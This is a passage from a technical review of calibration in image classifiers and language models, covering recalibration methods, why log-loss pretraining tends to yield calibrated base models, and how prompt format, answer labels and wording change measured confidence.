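| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.85 | 2.02 | 6.48 | 2.35 |
| 110-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 2.66 | 4.99 |
| 152-layer ResNet, ImageNet | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.36 | 4.77 |
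| Text classifier, 20 News | 8.02 | 4.11 | 3.60 | 5.52 |
| Text classifier, Reuters | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.75 | 1.15 |

On Reuters, all three methods made the ECE slightly worse, but the classifier was already so well calibrated that the changes could be due to chance. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which fits a full table of weights between the classes. For the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, it had to fit 10,100 parameters on 5,000 images, and it raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.5%.

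Histogram binning can also change the model's answers. With many classes, it fits a separate map for each class and picks the class with the highest corrected value. On ImageNet, this raised the ResNet's error rate from 22% to 48%.

Later image models showed that accurate networks are not necessarily overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image models from 16 families. The newest designs, including the Vision Transformer, which is built like a language model, were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated. They were still better calibrated after temperature scaling, so their advantage was not only lower average overconfidence.

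Within most model families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs but generally better calibrated on blurred or otherwise corrupted ones. Pretraining one model on 300 million images instead of 1.3 million left its ECE after temperature scaling at about 1.85%. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters most, but they call for further work to test this.

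### Early language models

The first language models examined this way were also fairly well calibrated, at least on data like their training data. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) studied BERT and RoBERTa, two models pretrained to fill in missing words. They trained each further as a classifier for three tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On test questions from the same sources as the training data, the ECEs were between 1.8% and 2.7%. Temperature scaling reduced them to between 0.8% and 1.1%.

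A temperature fitted on one dataset could do little to improve calibration on questions from a different source. When RoBERTa was trained to choose the best continuation of a scene, the temperature fitted on that task reduced ECE only from 11.9% to 11.2% on a deliberately harder version. The harder version needed a temperature of 2.77, compared with 1.10 for the original.

Desai and Durrett also tried label smoothing, which trains the model to put 90% of its probability on the correct option and spread the rest over the others. Without temperature scaling, this brought RoBERTa's ECE to 2.1% on the harder version of the task but raised it from 1.8% to 8.8% on the original. Label smoothing made the model less confident on both versions, which helped only on the harder one, where it had been overconfident.

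BERT and RoBERTa were used as classifiers with a fixed set of labels. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested models that generate text (T5, BART and GPT-2). For each question, they took a set of candidate answers, computed the probability of each answer's text, and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. UnifiedQA, a T5 model with 3 billion parameters and extra training on question answering, got 77% of the multiple-choice questions right with an ECE of 0.095. On a harder test, it got 44% right with an ECE of 0.222. These ECEs were calculated over all candidate answers and would probably be larger for the top answer alone.

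Jiang and colleagues tried several repairs, with these results for the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Repair | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9% | 0.095 | 0.222 |
| Further training to separate right from wrong candidates | 76.9% | 0.057 | 0.144 |
| The same, plus temperature scaling | 76.9% | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| The same, plus decision trees | 77.1% | 0.055 | 0.088 |
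| The same, plus paraphrases of each answer | 76.7% | 0.051 | 0.122 |
| The same, plus a passage from Wikipedia | 74.4% | 0.051 | 0.130 |

The further training changed the weights, so it was not recalibration. Temperature scaling and the decision trees, which also used features such as question length, were recalibration in the strict sense. The last two repairs changed the text the model worked with. Adding up the probabilities of several paraphrases helped because the probabilities these models assign depend heavily on wording. In one example, the correct answer "devoted" got a probability of 0.04, while "dedicated" got 0.94.

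Temperature scaling gave the largest gain on the harder test, even though Jiang and colleagues had fitted the temperature on other question sets. However, when they combined several calibration methods, the fitted temperature was 1.35, higher than the best value of 1.13 for the main multiple-choice test, and the model became underconfident about its most confident answers.

Larger language models were better calibrated in these experiments. UnifiedQA with 11 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.067 on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.095 for the smaller version. Guo and colleagues saw the opposite when they enlarged image classifiers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a bigger model has more to learn from a large text collection, while a big network soon learns all it can from CIFAR-100. But *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) cites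 a 2021 study by Dan and Roth in which smaller pretrained language models gave more reliable predictions.

### Recalibrating today's language models

Temperature scaling remains a standard method when the model's probabilities are available. Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of 2.5 to correct an early RLHF model. This temperature affects only the confidence calculation, so the model can still generate answers at any other temperature. The scaling works equally well on the log probabilities of the answer options as on the raw scores, because the two differ only by a constant that cancels out.

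Many users of language models see only text, but they can still recalibrate the confidence the model states. Models state so few different numbers that a short lookup table can do this. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence for 600 answers, of which 480 are right, and 85% for 400 answers, of which 300 are right. The table would replace 95% with 80% and 85% with 75%. The new figures are calibrated, but they hardly help the user decide which answers to check, because the model's stated confidence contained little information about which were right. Corrections are also less reliable for values the model rarely states. If it gave 60% only 50 times, the share correct at 60% would be uncertain by up to about 14 points either way.

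A recalibration map can also improve other confidence signals. Huang and colleagues applied histogram binning to semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meanings of a model's sampled answers differ. On trivia questions, this cut GPT-3.5-turbo's rank-calibration error from 0.209 to 0.047 under one text-overlap measure of correctness.

*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different problem, which is how to choose a temperature for a new task that has no labelled answers. Shen, Das and colleagues train a small additional network to predict the right temperature from the questions alone. For each question, the network takes as input the language model's internal features, the numbers from which the model computes its next-token scores, and outputs a positive number. The temperature for a task is the average of these outputs over all its questions.

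The small network learns from other tasks with labelled answers to predict temperatures that give a low log loss, with a mild preference for temperatures near 1. The idea is that tasks with similar features should need similar temperatures. One temperature for each task worked better than a separate one for each question. Shen and colleagues report that the method slows the model down by about 0.5%, and that a network trained on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat also improved the calibration of the 70-billion-parameter version.

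*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) needs neither probabilities nor internal features. It has the model play a game of 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The model states its confidence in each answer and receives points under a proper logarithmic scoring rule. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a correct answer earns 60 and a wrong one loses 187. The record of the game, including whether the model was overconfident, then goes into the prompt before every new question, along with an instruction to think step by step.

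Fang and colleagues tested four models on three question sets and report that the average ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.130, a reduction of 58%. Most of this came from the step-by-step instruction:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Record of the game only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step instruction only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
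| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

The models got more questions right when they could work through them, which can lower ECE by itself. Two of the twelve combinations of model and question set, both involving school mathematics problems, account for nearly two thirds of the total reduction. On these problems, Llama 3.1 8B went from 13% to 82% correct and Gemma 3 27B from 30% to 95%. The record of the game still seems to help, since it lowered the average ECE from 0.166 to 0.130 when the models were already thinking step by step, but this is a much smaller effect than 58%.

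It is also doubtful that the scoring rule itself teaches the models. Fang and colleagues compared it with a rule that adds points for a right answer or subtracts the same number for a wrong one, in proportion to how far the confidence exceeds 25%. This second rule isn't strictly proper, although they call both rules that, because a player with a 60% chance of being right would get the best expected score by claiming 99%. Yet switching to it raised the average ECE by only 0.011 in a test with two models and two question sets, so the models probably respond more to the record of their errors than to the incentive.

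The methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Labelled answers | Access to the model | Suitable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | From the same task | Scores or probabilities of the options | Like those used for fitting |
| Lookup table for stated numbers | From the same task, ideally a hundred or more for each number | Text only | Like those used for fitting |
| Thermometer | From other tasks | Internal features and scores | A batch from one task, similar to the training tasks |
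| REHEARSE | 50 for the game, which can be on another subject | Text only | Worked on three other sets, with uneven gains |

Fang and colleagues describe their method as needing no labelled calibration set, but the game needs questions with known answers. These questions can come from a public test, which is much easier than labelling a company's own. For a fitted temperature or lookup table, the labelling may also have to be repeated, because the relationship between confidence and accuracy can change with a new version of the model, and a map fitted on one kind of question can fail on another.

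## Probabilities in base language models

A base model often needs little recalibration. But people who call base models calibrated can mean different things, and the evidence differs for each:

- Next-token probabilities: where the model gives its top token a probability of 0.4, that token comes next 40% of the time.
- Answer-label probabilities: where the model gives its preferred option on an exam question 0.7, that option is correct 70% of the time.
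- Sampled confidence: where 70% of the model's repeated answers to a question agree in meaning, the answer they share is correct 70% of the time.

Calibration in one of these senses does not guarantee it in another. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the letter that answers an exam question, and the model gives these letters a probability of 0.9 but gets only 60% right. The exam questions would change the ECE over all tokens by at most 0.000003, so the model could look well calibrated on ordinary text and still be overconfident on exams. Sampled confidence differs even more from the token probabilities because it adds up the probabilities of many texts with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

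### Why log loss rewards calibration

Pretraining minimises log loss, and miscalibration makes log loss higher than it needs to be. Suppose that whenever a model gives its top token a probability of 0.7, that token comes next only 60% of the time. A correction would lower the top token's probability to 0.6 and multiply the probabilities of all the other tokens by 4/3. In the 60% of cases where the top token comes next, the loss rises by ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154. In the other 40%, it falls by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288. On average, the correction lowers the loss by 0.023 per token.

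Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove the general version for binary outcomes. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, such as log loss or the Brier score, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its probabilities would improve its expected score. The best replacement for each probability is the frequency with which the outcome occurs when the forecaster gives that probability, so the replacement improves the score unless the two already match.

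Minimising log loss does not always lead to calibration. Błasiok and colleagues give an example using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve by minimising log loss. In their example, the outcome never happens when the single input x is below −1, always happens when x is above 1, and happens half the time in between. An S-shaped curve cannot match these steps, so just below x = 1 it gives a probability above 0.5 where the true probability is 0.5. A constant forecast of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated here, but its log loss is higher than the fitted curve's.

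A large neural network could represent a correction to its own probabilities with a few extra layers, so a network that has trained long enough should already have learned any correction that is both simple and useful. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a heuristic explanation, not as a theorem about real networks. They do prove, for squared loss, that the calibration error is small if no smooth correction could lower the loss by much. If no such correction could lower the loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error, a relative of smooth ECE, is at most 0.01.

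The reduction in loss has to hold on new text as well as on the training text. The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested had overfitted small sets of images, but many language models see each training text only once, so their loss on training text stays close to their loss on new text. Nakkiran and colleagues add that language model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while classifier developers often care only about the error rate and keep training.

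### Next-token probabilities

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured next-token calibration in Pythia, eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text collection, the Pile. They picked a random position in each of 100,000 text samples and checked whether the model's predicted token was the real one. The ECE was below 0.1 for every model and varied little with size. This threshold is loose, since the model in the table of 1,000 answers is also below it, with an ECE of 0.08.

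Zhu and colleagues also followed the 1.4-billion-parameter model through training. Its accuracy and calibration both improved quickly at first, then accuracy kept rising while the ECE stayed low and roughly flat, so a model can be well calibrated long before it has finished learning. When they tested only the first token of names and other entities in Wikipedia text, larger models were clearly better calibrated as well as more accurate. The effect of size on calibration therefore depends on which tokens the test includes.

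In these tests, the model always predicts the next token of human-written text. When a model continues its own text for long enough, its probabilities drift. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compare a model's average log loss per token on human text with its entropy, which is the same average computed over tokens that the model itself samples. The two would be equal if the model's probabilities matched those of human text.

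Cao and colleagues gave base models from four families the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia articles, stories and programs, and let them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. The entropy of the generated text started close to the log loss on human text and then grew with length, while the log loss stayed constant or fell slightly. They attribute this growth to a model sometimes sampling a token it hardly saw in training, which makes its later predictions worse.

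On articles and stories, the gap between entropy and log loss shrank only slightly as models got bigger. It scaled as model size to the power of about −0.05, so a model ten times larger has a gap about 11% smaller. For code the exponent was about −0.3, so a tenfold increase in size roughly halves the gap.

The log-loss argument also fails for this drift. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) proves that a one-parameter correction could improve a model and bring its entropy closer to the true value. But Cao and colleagues point out that the correction is impractical to compute because it requires a sum over all possible texts. A model can't easily learn it in training, even though it would lower the loss.

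### Answer labels

In a well-known 2022 study, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each pretrained on 850 billion tokens. They gave the models every multiple-choice task in BIG Bench, labeled each option with a letter, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each letter.

The largest models were well calibrated, including on MMLU and on sets meant to be difficult, such as LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning, and TruthfulQA, which collects questions that many people answer wrongly. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it was better when the prompt contained five solved examples instead of none. These examples came from the same tests as the questions, so they also showed what kind of question would follow.

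Kadavath and colleagues then turned the BIG Bench questions into true-or-false questions by pairing each one with its correct answer and with one random wrong answer. The 52-billion-parameter model was again well calibrated, except at very high and very low probabilities, where it was overconfident. Calibration was worse when a model had to write out the option instead of its letter, or when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

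Zhu and colleagues found a similar trend on MMLU, but with much weaker models. All the Pythia models scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, yet the ECE fell steadily with size because the larger models gave lower and less varied confidence. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be more aware of what they can't do, but a model that gave each option 0.25 would also have an ECE close to zero here. The trend therefore shows only that the larger models were less overconfident about questions that none of them could answer. In the same test on four other model families, the ECE fell steadily with size in Llama 2, FLAN-T5 and OPT, but not always in the original LLaMA.

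### Grouping answers by meaning

Outside exams, a model writes its answer freely, and no single token carries the answer. Suppose a researcher asks a model 50 times which city hosted the 1912 Olympics:

| Answer | Times | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Stockholm" | 18 | Stockholm |
| "It was Stockholm" | 11 | Stockholm |
| "The 1912 Games took place in Stockholm" | 6 | Stockholm |
| "London" | 10 | London |
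| "It was Antwerp" | 5 | Antwerp |

The most common wording has a share of 0.36, but 35 of the 50 answers mean Stockholm, so the sampled confidence is 0.70.

Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple measured sampled confidence by putting five solved examples in the prompt and sampling 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, using up to 10,000 questions from each set. For most mathematics problems, a program extracted the final number or expression. For other questions, a second language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, extracted the core of each answer and identified which answers meant the same thing. The tested model was correct on a question if its most common answer meant the same as the reference answer.

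These confidence values have some noise. If the true share is 0.70, an estimate from 50 samples has a standard deviation of about 0.065. The confidence also comes out too low if equivalent answers, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA", are mistakenly put in separate groups.

### The link between calibration and log loss

Nothing in pretraining refers to the meaning of whole answers, so it isn't obvious that sampled confidence should be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the log-loss argument to explain why it could be. They consider adjustments that multiply the probability of every text in the most common group by exp(τ(v)) and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. Here v is the group's share, and τ is any function of v with values between −1 and 1.

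Suppose the model's most common answer is right on only 60% of the questions where its share is 0.70. Multiplying the probability of the texts that give this answer by 0.643, then renormalizing, lowers the share to 0.60 and reduces log loss by 0.023 per question, as in the example with tokens.

Their theorem is that a model's sampled confidence is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its log loss on that set. It holds for any model and any way of grouping the answers. For a small adjustment, the change in loss is proportional to

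the average of τ(v) × (v − y),

where y is 1 if the most common answer is correct and 0 if not. In the example, v − y averages 0.1 when v is 0.70, so a negative τ(0.70) lowers the loss. If the model is calibrated, the average is zero for every τ. Larger adjustments cannot help either, because the loss is a convex function of the adjustment.

The theorem alone doesn't show that real models are calibrated. That conclusion also requires assuming that pretraining leaves no easily learned adjustment that would lower the loss. An earlier proof about training somewhat larger networks partly supports this assumption, but it doesn't cover language models as developers train them.

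The assumption also has to hold for each kind of question, not only for the pretraining text as a whole. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can learn separate adjustments for trivia and mathematics if it can tell the two apart, which is easy for the question sets they used.

### Predicting one's own answer

It is less clear when such an adjustment is easy to learn, because a model writes one token at a time. To make Stockholm less likely as an answer, it has to change its probabilities from the first word onwards. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjusted probability of each next token is proportional to

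original probability × (1 + (exp(τ(v)) − 1) × g),

where g is the probability that the answer will end up in the most common group if the text continues with that token. The table below applies this to the first word of the answer in the Olympics example, treating each word as one token:

| First word | Original probability | g | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stockholm" | 0.36 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
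| "It" | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| "London" | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| "The" | 0.12 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

The probability of "It" stays about the same because a sentence that starts with "It" can go on to name either Stockholm or Antwerp. The adjustment comes later, in the probabilities of the two city names.

To compute the multipliers, the model needs to estimate g, which means predicting what it is going to answer, but it doesn't need to know the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small additional circuit is enough to make the adjustment if the model has good estimates of g. They have not proved that pretraining would find this circuit.

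They conclude that a base model's sampled confidence will be calibrated if the model can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. The steps have different kinds of support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Sampled confidence is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of the given kind lowers the loss | Proved |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned adjustment that would lower the loss | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker, related result |
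| A model that can predict its own answers can easily make the adjustment | Proved that a small circuit is enough, but not that training finds it |
| Base models that can easily learn to predict their own answers are calibrated | Conjectured, with support from experiments |

The argument for expecting calibration depends on log loss, so it doesn't apply after training that rewards responses instead. It also requires questions that resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, because its questions are about common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA, but this doesn't contradict the argument, because they measured the probabilities of answer labels after showing the model the options.

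### More than 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the prediction on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, including both base models and versions with further training. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on mathematics problems, after writing out their reasoning. There were four question sets:

- GSM8K: school mathematics problems.
- OpenMathInstruct-2: mostly competition-level mathematics.
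- TriviaQA: trivia questions.
- SimpleQA: factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

The study covered more than 650 combinations of model, answer style and question set. The theory predicts calibration only for base models that answer directly, and nearly all of these were well calibrated on all four question sets. Their calibration was similar whether they answered in a phrase or a full sentence, although sentences allow many more wordings. Models with further training were often poorly calibrated, and base models that reasoned before answering were poorly calibrated on mathematics.

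A well-calibrated model's answers to hard questions vary a lot. If the model is right on 10% of a set of questions, its average sampled confidence on them must be about 0.10, so its 50 answers to a typical question must mostly disagree. A user who asks only once gets a single answer, which is usually wrong, and can't see this disagreement.

A separate experiment by Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether calibration depends on a model's ability to predict its own answers. They sampled 50 answers from the base model for each training question from GSM8K. They then used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, to teach the model to give the same final answers straight after the question, even if the base model normally reasons first. The test needs no answer key because the training data are the model's own answers, right or wrong.

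They measured the gap between the add-on's predictions and the model's real distribution of answers by subtracting the entropy of the answers from the add-on's log loss. A perfect add-on would have a gap of zero. In the Olympics example, the answers have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their entropy is 0.80. An add-on that predicted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would have a log loss of 0.89, a gap of 0.09.

The experiment covered 15 cases, pairing five Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with all three answer styles. Where the gap was small, the base model's calibration error was also small. Both were large in every case where the model reasoned first and in one other case, where the smallest model answered in sentences. This supports the conjecture, but the evidence covers only one model family and one question set. It also comes mostly from comparing direct answers with answers given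 after reasoning, and other differences between the two could affect calibration.

The procedure resembles the one Kadavath and colleagues used earlier to train P(IK). They sampled 30 answers to each question and trained the model to predict how many would be correct, which requires an answer key. The LoRA add-on learns to predict which answers the model will give rather than how often they will be correct.

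### Does calibration improve with size?

Nakkiran and colleagues found no link between size and calibration for base models that answer directly. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Because developers seldom publish how they trained their models, the study used accuracy as a stand-in for scale. More accurate models did not have lower calibration error. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, had found in 2022 that larger models were better calibrated.

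Both findings can be true because they concern different signals. Kadavath and colleagues measured the probability of an answer label, while Nakkiran and colleagues measured how often freely written answers agree. Nakkiran and colleagues note the earlier multiple-choice results and report no such improvement for sampled confidence. The Pythia results also suggest that the effect of size depends on what researchers measure, since calibration in the same eight models barely changed with size on ordinary text but improved steadily on MMLU.

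However, the comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the four models in the 2022 study shared one design and training method and differed mainly in size, while the 2025 study compared models from several developers. Differences between model families could hide a small effect of size within one family.

The theory also does not explain why answer labels should become better calibrated with size. A multiple-choice answer is a single token, so even a small model can easily predict its own distribution over the letters, and the theory suggests that models of every size should be calibrated. Small models are probably less well calibrated because exam questions with lettered options make up little of their training text, and they may not have learned to connect each letter to its option. If so, they could still reduce their loss on this format in ways that larger models already have. This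 would also fit the finding that solved examples in the prompt improve calibration, since they show the model how the format works.

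## How prompt format, answer labels and wording change measured calibration

Asking a question differently can change a model's measured confidence even though the model knows no more or less than before. Such a change is an artefact of elicitation. If only the answer labels change, from "A, B, C, D" to "1, 2, 3, 4", any change in confidence is an artefact. But confidence should change when the prompt adds relevant information, as it did when Kadavath and colleagues added a document containing the answer to a question and P(IK) rose. Solved examples fall somewhere in between, since they show the model the format but may also teach it something about the subject.

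### Several wordings of one answer

Suppose a model gives these probabilities to complete answers when asked for the first US president:

| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Washington" | 0.50 |
| "George Washington" | 0.38 |
| "George Washington, the first US president" | 0.02 |
| "Thomas Jefferson" | 0.06 |
| "John Adams" | 0.04 |

The model gives Washington a total probability of 0.90 across all wordings of the answer. But if a test lists "George Washington", "Thomas Jefferson" and "John Adams", and the researcher uses the probability of each option's text as the model's confidence, Washington gets only 0.38. If the model is right on 90% of such questions, it will look underconfident by 52 percentage points. Rescaling the three options to add up to 1 raises Washington's probability to 0.79, which is still too low. If the test uses the longest wording instead, Washington gets 0.02 and the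 program picks Jefferson.

GPT-3's preferred answer can change with the wording of an option, an effect that *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) names in its title. In the paper's example, GPT-3 correctly prefers "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it prefers "Canada" when "USA" is written as "U.S. of A.".

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures competition between wordings as the probability of all wordings of the options minus the probability of the listed wordings. When the test lists "George Washington", this is 0.90 − 0.38 = 0.52. Competition cannot change the chosen answer if the total probability of all unlisted texts is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If the test lists "Washington" instead, the unlisted texts have a probability of 0.40 and the gap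 is 0.44, so competition cannot change the answer. The confidence is still 0.50 instead of 0.90, so competition can distort calibration even when it can't affect accuracy.

Holtzman and colleagues correct for the competition by dividing each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:". On COPA, a test of cause and effect, this raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 85.2% to 89.2%. But the corrected scores can't be used as confidences because they aren't probabilities. An option whose probability is 0.0001 after the neutral prompt and 0.02 after the question gets a score of 200.

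To test whether competition was the cause, they reversed the COPA questions, so that the model scored the same text ("the bar closed") after each possible reason. In the original questions, changing one reason from "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30AM" made that reason about 55 times less likely as an answer. In the reversed version, the same change made almost no difference to the probability of "the bar closed". They conclude that competition is the main reason why plain probabilities do worse than corrected ones. The accuracy figures support this only in part, because plain probabilities did better on the reversed questions than on the originals for four of the eight models, equally well for one and worse for three, including the largest.

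### Letters instead of full answers

Lettered options avoid this competition. Kadavath and colleagues found better calibration with them than with the default BIG Bench format, in which the model writes out an option in full. Both formats show the model the options before it answers, so the difference is in the form of the answer.

When answer options are labeled with letters, the model may give most of its probability to tokens that are not option letters. Suppose it gives A 0.06, B 0.01, and C and D 0.005 each, while the other 0.92 goes to words that might begin an explanation. The raw confidence in A is 0.06, but rescaling the four letter probabilities to add up to 1 raises it to 0.75.

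*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared ECEs calculated from raw and rescaled probabilities for five instruction-tuned models on five datasets, with five versions of the prompt. The two ECEs differed by 0.149 on average across the 125 combinations, and by more than 0.20 in a quarter of them. The median difference was 0.065, so large differences in a minority of combinations account for much of the average. The gap was widest when the prompt contained three solved examples or changed the format of the answer. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with rescaled ones when judging whether film reviews were positive. Anyone comparing published ECEs therefore needs to know which calculation each one used.

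### "None of the above"

The rescaled probabilities only show how the model weighs the listed options against each other. Kadavath and colleagues tested whether it could judge each option independently by replacing the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", which became the correct answer when the original last option had been correct.

Accuracy fell considerably, and calibration for the last option got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and showing it 20 solved examples instead of five did not help.

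Lower accuracy is to be expected when the correct answer is "none of the above", because the task is harder. A model can answer an ordinary multiple-choice question by finding the most plausible option, but to choose "none of the above" it has to be confident that every other option is wrong. The models' tendency to avoid the phrase looks more like a bias. These results are from 2022 and may not hold for current models.

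### Biases towards particular answers

A model can also favour an answer whatever the question. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues identified three such biases in GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021):

- Majority label bias: the model prefers answers that appear often among the solved examples in the prompt.
- Recency bias: it prefers answers that appear near the end of the prompt. After three positive film reviews and one negative one, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
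- Common token bias: it prefers words that are common in its pretraining text. When it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

With the same four film reviews as examples, changing only their order could move the model's accuracy from 54% to 93%.

To measure the combined bias, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with a content-free input such as "N/A". With two solved examples, one positive and one negative, GPT-3 still rated "N/A" 61.8% positive, where an unbiased model would give 50%. They divided the probability of each answer by the probability the model gave that answer for the content-free input. For a review that the model rates 60% positive, this gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. A review rated 70% positive stays positive, but its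 confidence falls to 59% after the two scores are rescaled to sum to 1.

The correction requires no labelled answers, and it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on news topics from 61% to 86% with four solved examples in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues compare their "calibration" to zeroing a weighing scale and note that this is a different goal from matching confidence to accuracy. With two possible answers, dividing and rescaling has the same effect as Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −0.48, so it can't correct a model that is too confident in both directions. For example, a review rated 99% positive would still be rated 98% positive.

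Position can matter for lettered options too, but a model that seems to prefer a letter may actually prefer the text beside it. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) tested this by asking three models about 60 medical cases, with the options for how urgently to seek care in all 23 alternative orders. The models picked the same letter about as often as chance would predict, but the same text 64% to 82% of the time, so position did not explain the apparent letter preference. The original order still exaggerated the differences between the models, whose accuracy ranged from 55% to 82% in that order but only from about 70% to 76% across the shuffled ones.

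### The space before the letter

Even a space can change the result. Many tests end the prompt with "Answer:" and read the probabilities of the next token. The researcher can put a space after the colon and look up the bare letter "D", or leave the space out and look up " D", a different token that includes the space. Published studies use both methods. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared them for 15 open models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, rescaling the probabilities of the four letters to add up to 1. Some of the ECEs, in percent, were:

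| Model | Bare letter | Space and letter together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Neo 2.7B | 12.00 | 4.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.19 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 3.91 | 4.87 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 20.34 | 20.36 |

Keeping the space with the letter gave a lower ECE for 12 of the 15 models and higher accuracy for all of them, probably because this matches how the models split ordinary text. In "Answer: D", the last token is normally " D", so a bare "D" after a separate space is less common. The most accurate model also changed, from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B.

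The ECE of the four models labelled as instruction-tuned changed by less than one percentage point. Most of Gemma 3 4B's 7.40% ECE can be attributed to the space, but Gemma 3 4B Instruct's 20% cannot. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.8% on this many questions by chance, so differences among the lowest values in the table do not show which models are better calibrated.

The study could not include closed models because their developers do not release the scores of all next tokens. Researchers can still ask these models to state their confidence, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that stated confidence also depends on how the request is phrased. For instruction-tuned models, the chat template, which marks who wrote each part of the text, is another formatting choice.

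### Paraphrased questions

Wording can also change measured confidence on questions without answer options. Suppose a model answers "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" with the same name in nine of ten samples, but answers "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" with that name in only five of ten. Its sampled confidence in that answer is 0.9 for the first wording and 0.5 for the second, although the questions mean the same thing. Pooling the samples from both wordings gives 0.7.

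Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested whether pooling helps. They took 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and spread a fixed number of samples over different numbers of paraphrases. They converted each answer to a vector that represents its meaning and used the spread of the vectors as the measure of uncertainty. They call their results calibration, but they report AUROC, so the results concern discrimination. These are the AUROCs, in percent, for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, as a base model and as a chat model that also had preference training:

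| Model and questions | One wording, 12 samples | Six wordings, 2 samples each |
|---|---|---|
| Base, TriviaQA | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| Chat, TriviaQA | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Base, Natural Questions | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| Chat, Natural Questions | 68.1 | 73.1 |

Paraphrasing hardly helped the base model but improved the chat model by four to five points, closing about half the gap between them. Sensitivity to wording can therefore explain only part of the chat model's disadvantage.

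Cox and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in answers was between paraphrases rather than within them. With two wordings and six samples each, this share would be about 17% by chance alone. On TriviaQA it was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model, and on Natural Questions it was 26% and 32%. They conclude that later training makes models overfit to particular wordings. The chat model's higher shares are consistent with this, but the base model's shares are also well above chance, and the comparison covers only one pair of small models from 2023.

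For GPT-3.5, Cox and colleagues compared paraphrasing with raising the temperature. Both improved AUROC, but higher temperatures lowered accuracy and paraphrasing did not.

### Averaging and reporting the spread

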